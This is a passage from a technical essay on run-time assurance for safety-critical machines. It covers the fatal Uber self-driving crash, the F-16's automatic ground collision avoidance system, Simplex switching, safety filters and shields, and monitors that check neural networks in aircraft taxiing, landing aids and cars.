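Uber's self-driving car was travelling at 43 mph when it detected Elaine Herzberg, about six seconds before hitting her, according to Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). It was then about 115 metres away, roughly three times the distance it needed to stop. But the software didn't consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the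 design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not recognise that a bicycle was moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Then a feature called action suppression delayed the braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It blocked any planned braking for one second and left the safety driver to take over. The driver began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

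With 1.2 seconds left before the impact, the car probably couldn't have stopped in time. If it braked at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, it would have had to start responding about 1.9 seconds before the impact. Responding at 1.2 seconds would still have cut the impact speed to about 28 mph and the collision's energy by roughly half.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which might have helped, but Heavy Duty Trucking reports that both were deactivated whenever Uber's system was driving. This left the driver as the only fallback, and Tempe police determined that the driver had been watching a television show.

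Accounts differ on whether the system warned the driver. The Los Angeles Times (2018), reporting the investigators' preliminary findings, wrote that the system was not designed to alert the driver. IEEE Spectrum, describing the final findings, reported an alert. Either way, a distracted driver had at most about a second to look up, understand the situation and brake.

Uber had a reason to pause before braking, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. But the pause was too long for a danger that the software might recognise only at the last moment. Braking gently while the software confirmed the alarm would have been better, because it would have slowed the car somewhat in a real emergency and done little harm in a false alarm. Restoring an independent emergency brake would have helped more. After the crash, Uber enabled automatic emergency stops and put two drivers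 in each car, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force also had to balance late responses against false alarms when it fitted the F-16 fighter with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system monitors the pilot's flying, and its fallback is an autopilot manoeuvre. ASTM includes a ground collision system among the examples in F3269.

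Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes the research that persuaded the Air Force to adopt automatic ground-collision avoidance. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began reviewing accident records. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the aircraft had to be able to act by itself.

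Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite-navigation position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it first prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, then gives control back. In the test programme that preceded the current system, the computer kept simulating the recovery manoeuvre in flight, allowing for fuel burned, weapons carried and its own processing delays. It continually recalculated the switching boundary because a heavy aircraft in a steep dive needs far more height to recover than a light one in a shallow dive.

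The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions ranks last because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. If the system kept seizing the controls, pilots would want to switch it off, and then it would prevent no collisions. The manoeuvre therefore starts at the last instant, and the designers accepted some risk of missing a collision in exchange for very few false alarms. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations and on recoveries that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves.

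A system designed not to interfere with the pilot may still need to limit overrides once a recovery has begun. Pilots insisted on having final authority, so the test team at first let them override the manoeuvre at any time, but it changed its mind after testing. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the test director, Mark Skoog, as saying that even a slight override in the wrong direction would send the aircraft through its minimum altitude. A system that waits until the last instant to act leaves no room for a mistaken correction. The operational version does have an override, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

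Shapiro reports that testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. In a later case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from an altitude of more than 3 miles to below 4,400 feet before the system recovered it.

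The latest figure comes from Lockheed Martin, which credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives one fewer of each. Both counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The saves themselves are still convincing, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The US Navy has tested a comparable system for its older F/A-18s, and Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports that it is ready for service.

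### Handing back control and repeated switching

Auto GCAS can return control to the pilot quickly because the danger was the flight path, which the climb has corrected. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft starts to descend again, the monitor can trigger another recovery. Returning control to a faulty computer is riskier because the fallback may have brought the machine back to a safe state without fixing the fault.

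The first edition of F3269 distinguished temporary recovery, after which the complex function gets control back, from terminal recovery, in which the fallback keeps control until the flight ends. Temporary recovery keeps the machine more useful, especially after a false alarm, but it can lead to chattering, which is rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback. Suppose the landing aid's error hovers around the 20-metre threshold. A monitor that restored the aid whenever the error fell below 20 metres would repeatedly turn the position estimate on and off, and an autopilot using it might lurch each time.

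To keep a monitor from repeatedly switching a component off and on, designers usually set a stricter condition for restoring the component than for disconnecting it. For example, the monitor might disconnect a landing aid when its error reaches 20 metres and restore it only after the error has stayed below 10 metres for five seconds. Alternatively, it could keep the aid off for the rest of the approach. That is probably the better choice here because an approach lasts only about 90 seconds, although a single false alarm would then leave the pilot without the aid for that landing.

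The complex controller also has to resume from the machine's current state. While the fallback is flying the aircraft, an ordinary autopilot may keep increasing its command to correct an error it can no longer affect. If it regains control with that command still stored, the aircraft will swerve. Designers prevent this by resetting the controller or making it track the fallback's actions.

According to the first edition of F3269, several recoveries in one mission could be a sign that the complex function was not performing properly. A designer could therefore allow two temporary recoveries and make the third terminal. Engineers should also investigate each alarm after the flight, or the fallback may hide a fault for years, as the interlocks on the Therac-20 did.

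### When the fallback can't cope

A fallback may not work if conditions differ from those its designers assumed. The 39-metre boundary for the car depends on a braking rate of 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 73 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until 39 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, even though the monitor works as designed and the brakes respond on time. To prevent this, the designer could make the monitor estimate the grip and move the boundary to 73 metres, or limit the car to about 14 m/s in the wet.

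Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design deals with software failures, but a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands. The simple controller may then no longer suit the machine. For example, an aircraft with a damaged wing may not recover from a bank that the intact aircraft could have handled easily. The paper proposes a more robust version of Simplex for software and physical failures that happen together.

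The fallback may also depend on the part that has failed. On 6 January 2026 an F-16V disappeared off Taiwan's east coast during a night mission. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or work out his altitude. The aircraft did not have the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), and Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up its installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

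Two alarms can also require opposite responses. One monitor may command a climb to avoid the ground while another commands a descent to avoid a second aircraft. F3269 requires the monitor to send the switch a single, unambiguous choice, and Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the designer must set clear priorities in advance. They also call for more research on how to choose between competing monitors and recovery functions. For fighters, Lockheed Martin and the US government have combined ground and air collision avoidance in one system.

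The landing aid also has a gap in its coverage in the last 430 metres before the runway, because the pilot can't break off the approach in time. F3269 would rule out using the aid there unless the designer supplied a faster recovery function. In fog the gap could extend over the whole approach.

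## Checking a learned component from outside

Engineers can treat a neural network as untrusted and check its effect on the machine instead of verifying the network itself. For example, if a network steers an aircraft along a runway, a monitor can check how far the aircraft is from the runway's edge, regardless of how the network works.

Checking a learned component from outside requires an independent measurement of the relevant quantity and a boundary that someone can write down. The landing aid has both in clear daylight with good satellite reception. The satellite fix measures position without using the camera, and the requirement limits the error at each distance, so the size of the network makes no difference to the monitor.

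### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the learned component in control and changes its command only as much as safety requires, whereas a Simplex switch takes control away from the component altogether. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety filter.

A filter has to recognise danger before anything has gone wrong. A car 10 metres from a wall at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The designer therefore writes a function, h, that is positive while the machine can still stay out of trouble, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a car that can brake at 6 m/s², a suitable function is:

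> h = distance to the obstacle − speed² ÷ 12

The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance the car has to spare. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

> dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If α is 1 per second, a car with 20 metres to spare may use up that margin at no more than 20 metres per second. When only 5 metres remain, the limit is 5 metres per second. The limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h can approach zero but can't go below it.

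For the car, dh/dt equals −speed × (1 + acceleration ÷ 6), because the obstacle gets closer and the stopping distance changes with speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². With α set to 1, one step of the filter goes like this:

1. The stopping distance is 33.3 metres, so h is 11.7 metres and may fall by at most 11.7 metres per second.
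2. The commanded acceleration would make h fall by 20 × (1 + 1/6), or 23.3 metres per second, which is twice the limit.
3. The highest acceleration that satisfies the condition is 6 × (11.7 ÷ 20 − 1), or −2.5 m/s².
4. The filter sends the permitted command nearest to the original one, which is to brake at 2.5 m/s².

If the controller had commanded braking at 4 m/s², the filter would have passed the command unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the car is 43.0 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 19.75 m/s, h is 10.5 metres, and the filter repeats the calculation.

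The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. The table gives the highest acceleration it allows at 20 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² | +10 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 | +6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 11.7 m | −2.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

With a larger α, the filter intervenes later and then brakes more sharply. A Simplex switch is more abrupt still, since it does nothing until the car is close to the boundary and then brakes fully. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter's gradual response also avoids chattering but requires more computation.

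Finding the nearest safe value is easy when the filter has only one command to adjust. When the controller sets both steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Each safety condition rules out some combinations of steering and braking, and the filter picks the remaining combination with the smallest squared difference from the original command.

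At least one safe command must always be available. On a dry road one is, because full braking keeps h constant. But on a wet road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it can't reach the 4 m/s² that the filter in the table requires at 40 metres. The designer therefore has to account for the machine's real limits when defining h.

Using the distance alone as h would fail for a different reason. Its rate of change depends only on speed, which no command can alter instantly, so the filter could not enforce the condition by adjusting the command. Hobbs and colleagues consider finding a large safe region the main difficulty in building a filter. For complicated machines, the filter may have to simulate a backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation, much as the F-16's ground collision system does, instead of using a boundary written down in advance.

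The guarantee also holds only for the mathematical model of the machine, which in the example leaves out the delay before the brakes respond. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes handling such errors by predicting every position a drone might reach, given the uncertainty about wind and its own motion, instead of a single path. The full calculation is too slow to run in flight, so the paper proposes doing it beforehand and storing the results in tables, with predictions typically covering the next 5 to 20 seconds of flight. The wider the range of predicted positions, the more often the monitor will respond to a drone that was never going to leave its safe area.

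### Shields

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. A shield is a monitor that blocks actions that would violate a stated rule. Baheri and colleagues mention two kinds. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the program chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Suppose a program taxis an aircraft by choosing to go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, and the rule is never to enter a runway that another aircraft is using. The shield needs a model of where each action leads, because it must block both the move onto the runway and any earlier move that would leave the aircraft unable to stop in time. A filter that uses h instead of distance looks ahead in the same way.

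Filters and shields differ mainly in the commands they handle. A filter adjusts quantities such as braking force, so it is clear which safe command is nearest to the original. A shield usually handles separate actions, such as turning left, turning right or stopping. These have no obvious measure of nearness, so the designer must decide which action to substitute for an unsafe one. However, a shield can easily enforce rules about the order of actions, such as getting clearance before crossing.

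Shields are especially useful during training, when the program would otherwise have accidents while learning to avoid them. But a program that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions itself, unless its designers penalise it for attempting them. Removing the shield after training could therefore be dangerous.

Filters and shields both depend on accurate information about the machine's state and surroundings. If the car's distance reading comes from a network that has missed the obstacle, the filter will calculate a large h, as if the road were empty, and let the car accelerate. When a network handles perception, the monitor needs another source for the same information.

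### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

Researchers have tested this on an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline) and the heading error (its angle to the centreline). An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of this type with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Its input is 360 by 200 pixel colour images from a camera on the wing.

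The task suits an outside check because the danger is easy to define. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats running off the side of the runway as the accident to prevent, and exceeding the allowed distance from the centreline as the hazard that leads to it. Earlier testing had shown that the network needed a monitor. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining the network on such cases eliminated several of the failures.

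#### The Collins study

A team led by the avionics company Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system around the Boeing network, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
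|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the aircraft's velocity as measured by GPS | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate than vision |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |

The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. If the satellite receiver's sideways velocity is off by a constant 0.1 m/s, the position estimate will be off by 18 metres after three minutes. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² produces the same 18-metre error in one minute, because its error accumulates twice, first into velocity and then into position. The vision monitor doesn't drift this way, so the system uses it to reset the satellite estimate.

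A selector continually picks the monitor with the best estimate. A second program predicts where the aircraft would end up if it had to stop, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops less often on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is also a hazard. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

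To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and had to taxi at 16:00, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents example runs rather than failure rates, so the study shows that the design can work but not how reliably. The team later worked on collision avoidance, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the team's 2022 paper on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

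The three monitors are not fully independent. If the vision monitor mistakes the line along the runway's edge for the centreline, it can pass that error to the satellite monitor when resetting it. The inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two has the better estimate, so it can start with the same error. If the vision monitor shares the network's camera, a dirty lens could cause errors in both. Limiting how far one reset can move the estimate would catch the largest of these errors.

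#### NASA's centreline-tracking system

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a different approach to a similar taxiing system. The researchers first used statistics to find the conditions in which the system failed, then wrote rules to keep it out of them.

Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes. Testing every combination of 20 starting positions, 20 headings and 10 times of day would take 4,000 runs, or 200 hours. SYSAI, an analysis program by He and Schumann, needs far fewer runs. After each one, it updates a statistical model that predicts how far the aircraft will stray, then chooses the test that should be most informative next, usually one near the predicted border between safe and unsafe. The researchers set that border at 40 feet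 (about 12 metres) from the centreline.

The analysis showed that the network's performance depended strongly on the time of day. The network had been trained only on images taken at 9:00. It did well enough in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 14:00, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera. He and Schumann therefore added a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

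That rule is easy to check, but it uses the time of day as a stand-in for the shadow. The shadow would fall at a different time in another season or on a runway that points in another direction. A rule based on the sun's angle to the runway would predict the shadow more reliably. The 14:30 limit also includes half an hour in which performance had already begun to drop.

The R2U2 monitor checks the rules during taxiing, using signals it reads once a second. Under one rule, an aircraft must not remain well to the right of the centreline and still pointing right for more than 10 seconds. At 5 m/s and an angle of 5 degrees, an aircraft moves another 4.4 metres sideways in that time, so the threshold for "well to the right" must be at least 4.4 metres from the edge.

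R2U2 can also switch between two networks. One performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens, while the other is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. If the monitor detects dirt on any of those parts of the lens, it selects the second network. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule prevents it from switching back and forth too often.

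The rule about drifting right has a serious weakness, because the cross-track and heading errors it uses come from the network. If the network's estimate puts the aircraft on the centreline while the aircraft is drifting towards the grass, the rule won't detect the drift. The monitor also receives a starting position and a speed from the navigation system, but He and Schumann don't treat those measurements as verified. Their rules protect well against conditions that the analysis already linked to failure. The Collins design protects better against a wrong estimate with no known cause, because it measures the cross-track error separately.

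### Perception Simplex

A car has to avoid objects that aren't on any map, so a satellite position is not enough. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that involved automated driving and had been investigated. They found that the software had repeatedly missed or disregarded something in the vehicle's path, and they designed a monitor for only this failure.

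The monitor uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. It only has to detect a solid object, measure how close it is and work out which part of the road it blocks, without identifying it as a lorry or a pedestrian. If the monitor underestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car merely brakes too early. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so the design needs a firm limit on that error.

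The monitor finds obstacles with a conventional algorithm called Depth Clustering, which compares the points where neighbouring beams land. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is nearly level. When a beam hits the back of a car, the line becomes steep, and the algorithm marks an obstacle if the line's angle changes by more than 10 degrees. Because the method is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. The required height rises with distance because the beams spread apart and a low object can fit between them.

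At run time, the monitor checks whether the network has found each obstacle that the LiDAR algorithm finds. If the network has missed one, the monitor calculates whether the car could hit it before stopping, and brakes if so.

The proof also gives a maximum safe speed:

> speed = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking rate, L the delay before braking and D the distance within which the monitor is sure to detect the obstacle, less a safety margin. For a simulated car with a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. From these figures, D works out at about 21 metres, although the sensor's range was 100 metres. Its beams were too far apart to guarantee detecting an obstacle 0.75 metres high at a greater distance.

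The delay of 0.01 seconds seems too short. In the same tests, the obstacle detector alone took up to 0.038 seconds, and real brakes need time to act. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit would drop to 15.7 m/s, or 35 mph.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these to the algorithm's detections, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or misplaced and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no missed obstacles. This is good evidence that the geometry works on real data, although the same vehicle can be counted many times as it moves through a scene, and the researchers who reviewed the unmatched obstacles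 had also designed the system.

Another 2,400 simulations covered eight speeds and ten starting distances, and in some of them the obstacle was hidden from the network's output. The protected car did as well as an ideal car that braked from the first moment when it was below the speed limit, but had more collisions than the ideal car above the limit.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Its proof applies to the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not to the later steps that group points and remove noise. On the paper's typical figures, haze shortens the sensor's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A range of 100 metres would fall to 10 metres in haze, which allows a speed of about 12 m/s, and to 1 metre in dense fog, which allows less than 4 m/s.

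In the Uber crash in Tempe, a check that ignores classification would have avoided the software's confusion over what Elaine Herzberg was. But the guarantee would not have applied, because she was crossing the car's path and the car was traveling at 43 mph, above even the simulated car's limit. The monitor might still have reduced the speed of the impact.

### Letting the monitor use the network's output

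Perception Simplex has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. Four years later, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version in which the monitor and the network exchange information.

In one direction, the monitor sends the network's planner information about the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. The monitor checks that plan and brakes if it is unsafe. A safe plan, such as changing lanes, could let the car continue its journey. This approach is safe as long as the monitor never approves an unsafe plan and the car always starts from a state in which braking would work. The monitor uses no information from the network except the plan it is checking, which keeps the usual separation between them.

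The other direction is more controversial, because the monitor uses the network's estimate of the lanes. The monitor brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

#### When the proof applies

Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a diagram of functions, with arrows from each function to the ones that depend on it. They then prove which outputs the monitor can use without losing the original guarantee, which is that a failure of the obstacle detector alone can't cause a collision:

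- The monitor may use the output of a function that is independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that no chain of arrows connects one to the other. They put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use the output of a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a learned program that cleans up the images first. One fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and mislead the monitor as well.
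- They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

The ban on functions that feed the detector matches the landing aid's independence checklist, which bars the aid from using the monitor's satellite receiver in its calculations.

The proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary, the sensors work and the diagram contains no loops. The guarantee does not cover cases where lane detection also fails.

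#### What the design gains

The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with 10 runs for each design in each test. When they put a hidden obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected network crashed every time, while both monitored designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped every time. When they put the obstacle in the next lane, none of the designs crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only 1 run and Synergistic Simplex in 7. Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds to complete the route, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected network.

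Replanning was tested separately, in another simulator, because the first network couldn't accept instructions from the monitor. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The improvements are large, but the runs were few, and the two links have not yet worked together in one car.

#### The case against

The experiments assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they didn't test the danger the new link creates. If the network misses a stopped lorry and also places it in the wrong lane, Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex might only release the accelerator.

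Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both functions fail. Here f₁ is the chance that the lane fault alone causes unsafe driving, f₂ is the chance that the missed obstacle causes it if nothing intervenes, and f₃ is the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃.

| Design | Chance of unsafe driving when both fail | Example |
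|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |

They call the extra risk marginal, but their formula shows only that it lies between the other two. In this example, the extra risk nearly triples the figure for Perception Simplex. How much that matters depends on how often both functions fail together.

The two functions may fail together more often than the word "independent" suggests. In the proof, two functions are independent if neither depends on the other, even if both use the same sensors. In the test car, a single end-to-end network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR, so low sun or an unfamiliar road surface could make both wrong at once. Safety engineers use a stricter definition of independence for monitors, under which the shared network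 and sensors are possible common causes of failure.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. They compare lane detection with the brakes, which every such design assumes will work. But manufacturers develop brakes to strict standards and have decades of evidence about how they fail. A small lane error that is harmless to the steering can also switch the response to an obstacle between "brake" and "release the accelerator".

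Another practical objection is that, under DO-178B, a lane detector that can stop the monitor from braking would have to meet the monitor's own assurance level, and the monitor was added to avoid that burden. A cautious designer could adopt the replanning link now and keep lane estimates out of the monitor until a second source, such as an accurate map and satellite position, can confirm them.

### When there is nothing to compare with

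All these designs depend on finding a simpler way to measure the same thing. This is easiest when the monitor can be much less precise than the function it checks. A taxiing system may need to measure the aircraft's position to within a few centimetres to steer smoothly, but a monitor that only has to keep the aircraft on a wide runway can tolerate an error of a metre or two.

The landing aid has a smaller margin for error, because near the runway its monitor needs a reference with a typical error below about 3 metres. A satellite receiver that accurate could nearly guide the landing by itself. A camera is most valuable when satellite signals are jammed or unavailable, but the monitor then loses its reference while the pilot is depending on the aid.

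Conventional vision programs, the obvious replacement, proved too brittle for this task. LiDAR geometry can reveal an obstacle in the road because almost any solid object counts as one. A runway is flat, and its markings, lights and proportions distinguish it from a taxiway. Even a perfect position and an accurate map can't show that the airport has closed the runway and painted a cross on it.

Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For perception, they often cannot. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath note in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that vision networks also typically lack formal requirements, so there may be no written boundary to check. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they can extend Perception Simplex to other perception faults only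 where a verifiable algorithm exists for the task. If the landing aid has no satellite fix and no such algorithm, its monitor has to judge each answer from the image and the network's own behaviour.

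## Monitoring when correct output cannot be specified

Without a satellite fix, the landing aid's monitor has no rule for where the runway should appear in the image. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) explains that engineers of vision systems usually treat the labelled training data as the specification. The monitor therefore has to check the network indirectly, by looking for signs that it is processing an input its training did not cover.

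Dario and colleagues sort these indirect checks into three groups:

- A domain monitor checks whether the machine is inside its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the component is designed to work.
- A distribution monitor checks whether the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the component was trained.
- A scope monitor looks for signs that the input is outside the model scope, the set of inputs on which this particular network gives acceptable output.

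Domain and distribution monitors can reject an image before the network processes it. A scope monitor must run later because it uses the network's internal signals or its output. Many researchers also use "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that use internal signals, but Dario and colleagues don't. An unusual internal signal may come from an unusual image or from a network error on an ordinary image, and the signal alone doesn't identify the cause.

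### Checking the operating conditions

Dario and colleagues' domain monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude:

1. Read the position from a satellite receiver and the attitude from inertial sensors.
2. Convert the position into a distance and two angles relative to the runway.
3. Compare six values with the limits in the table.
4. If any value is outside its limits, reject the image.

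| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The path angles define a cone that narrows towards the runway. Two nautical miles out, the aircraft is allowed to be between 142 and 246 metres high and up to 259 metres to either side. At the inner end, the sideways limit is only about 10 metres. A rough position is enough for most of the approach, so an inertial estimate could probably replace the satellite fix for a while.

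Engineers can verify such rules as they would any other program. It is harder to choose conditions that affect the network's performance and that the aircraft can measure. Dario and colleagues' domain also requires clear daylight, but their images had no weather records, so the monitor checked only the cone.

A flight test by the German Aerospace Center shows how much a domain monitor can help. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone to stand in for an air taxi. A neural network was used to detect people on the landing site, with mannequins standing in for them. The domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a set area.

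The drone recorded 6,993 images over twelve flights, and the researchers labelled 587 of them by hand. Across all the labelled images, the network detected 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. When the researchers kept only images from inside the domain, those figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The gain is large partly because the team deliberately flew well outside the domain, at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. It would be smaller for an operator who stays near the limits. Even inside the domain, the network missed about one mannequin in eight, and a domain monitor cannot detect those misses.

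### Checking whether the image is unusual

An image has millions of pixel values, too many to compare with the training images one by one. Torens and colleagues reduce each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

| Measure | How the program computes it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey level | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Average strength of colour | Haze |
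| Entropy | How evenly the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change | Blur |

The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels at each grey level. Dividing the entropy by its maximum of 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. An image with a single grey level scores 0, an image that is half black and half white scores 1 ÷ 8, or 0.125, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally scores 1.

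Dario and colleagues built their distribution monitor from the same measures:

1. Compute the four numbers for every training image.
2. Fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the values of each measure.
3. Set limits that cut off the extreme ends of each curve, for example the outermost 1%.
4. At run time, compute the four numbers for the new image and reject it if any is outside its limits.

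If each pair of limits excludes 1% of the training images and the measures vary independently, the four checks together exclude about 4%. The share can be much higher on images of new runways.

Because the method checks each measure separately, it can miss an unusual combination of values. A very bright image with few edges may pass both checks even if no training image had both properties. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from the average while accounting for how the values usually vary together.

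On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens imitated a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure never rose above 0.01, whereas it never fell below 0.1 on the flights inside the domain. The monitor could detect this fault easily, but only because the designers had thought to measure edges.

### Checking the network's internal signals

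A network passes an image through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed recording which numbers occur when the network is right and rejecting any answer that comes with different ones. Their box monitor works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on labelled data, usually its training data, and record the neurons' values in a layer near the output.
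2. Keep only the values from cases that the network got right.
3. Group similar sets of values into clusters.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
5. At run time, record the same neurons. Accept the answer if their values fall inside one of the boxes for that answer, and reject it otherwise.

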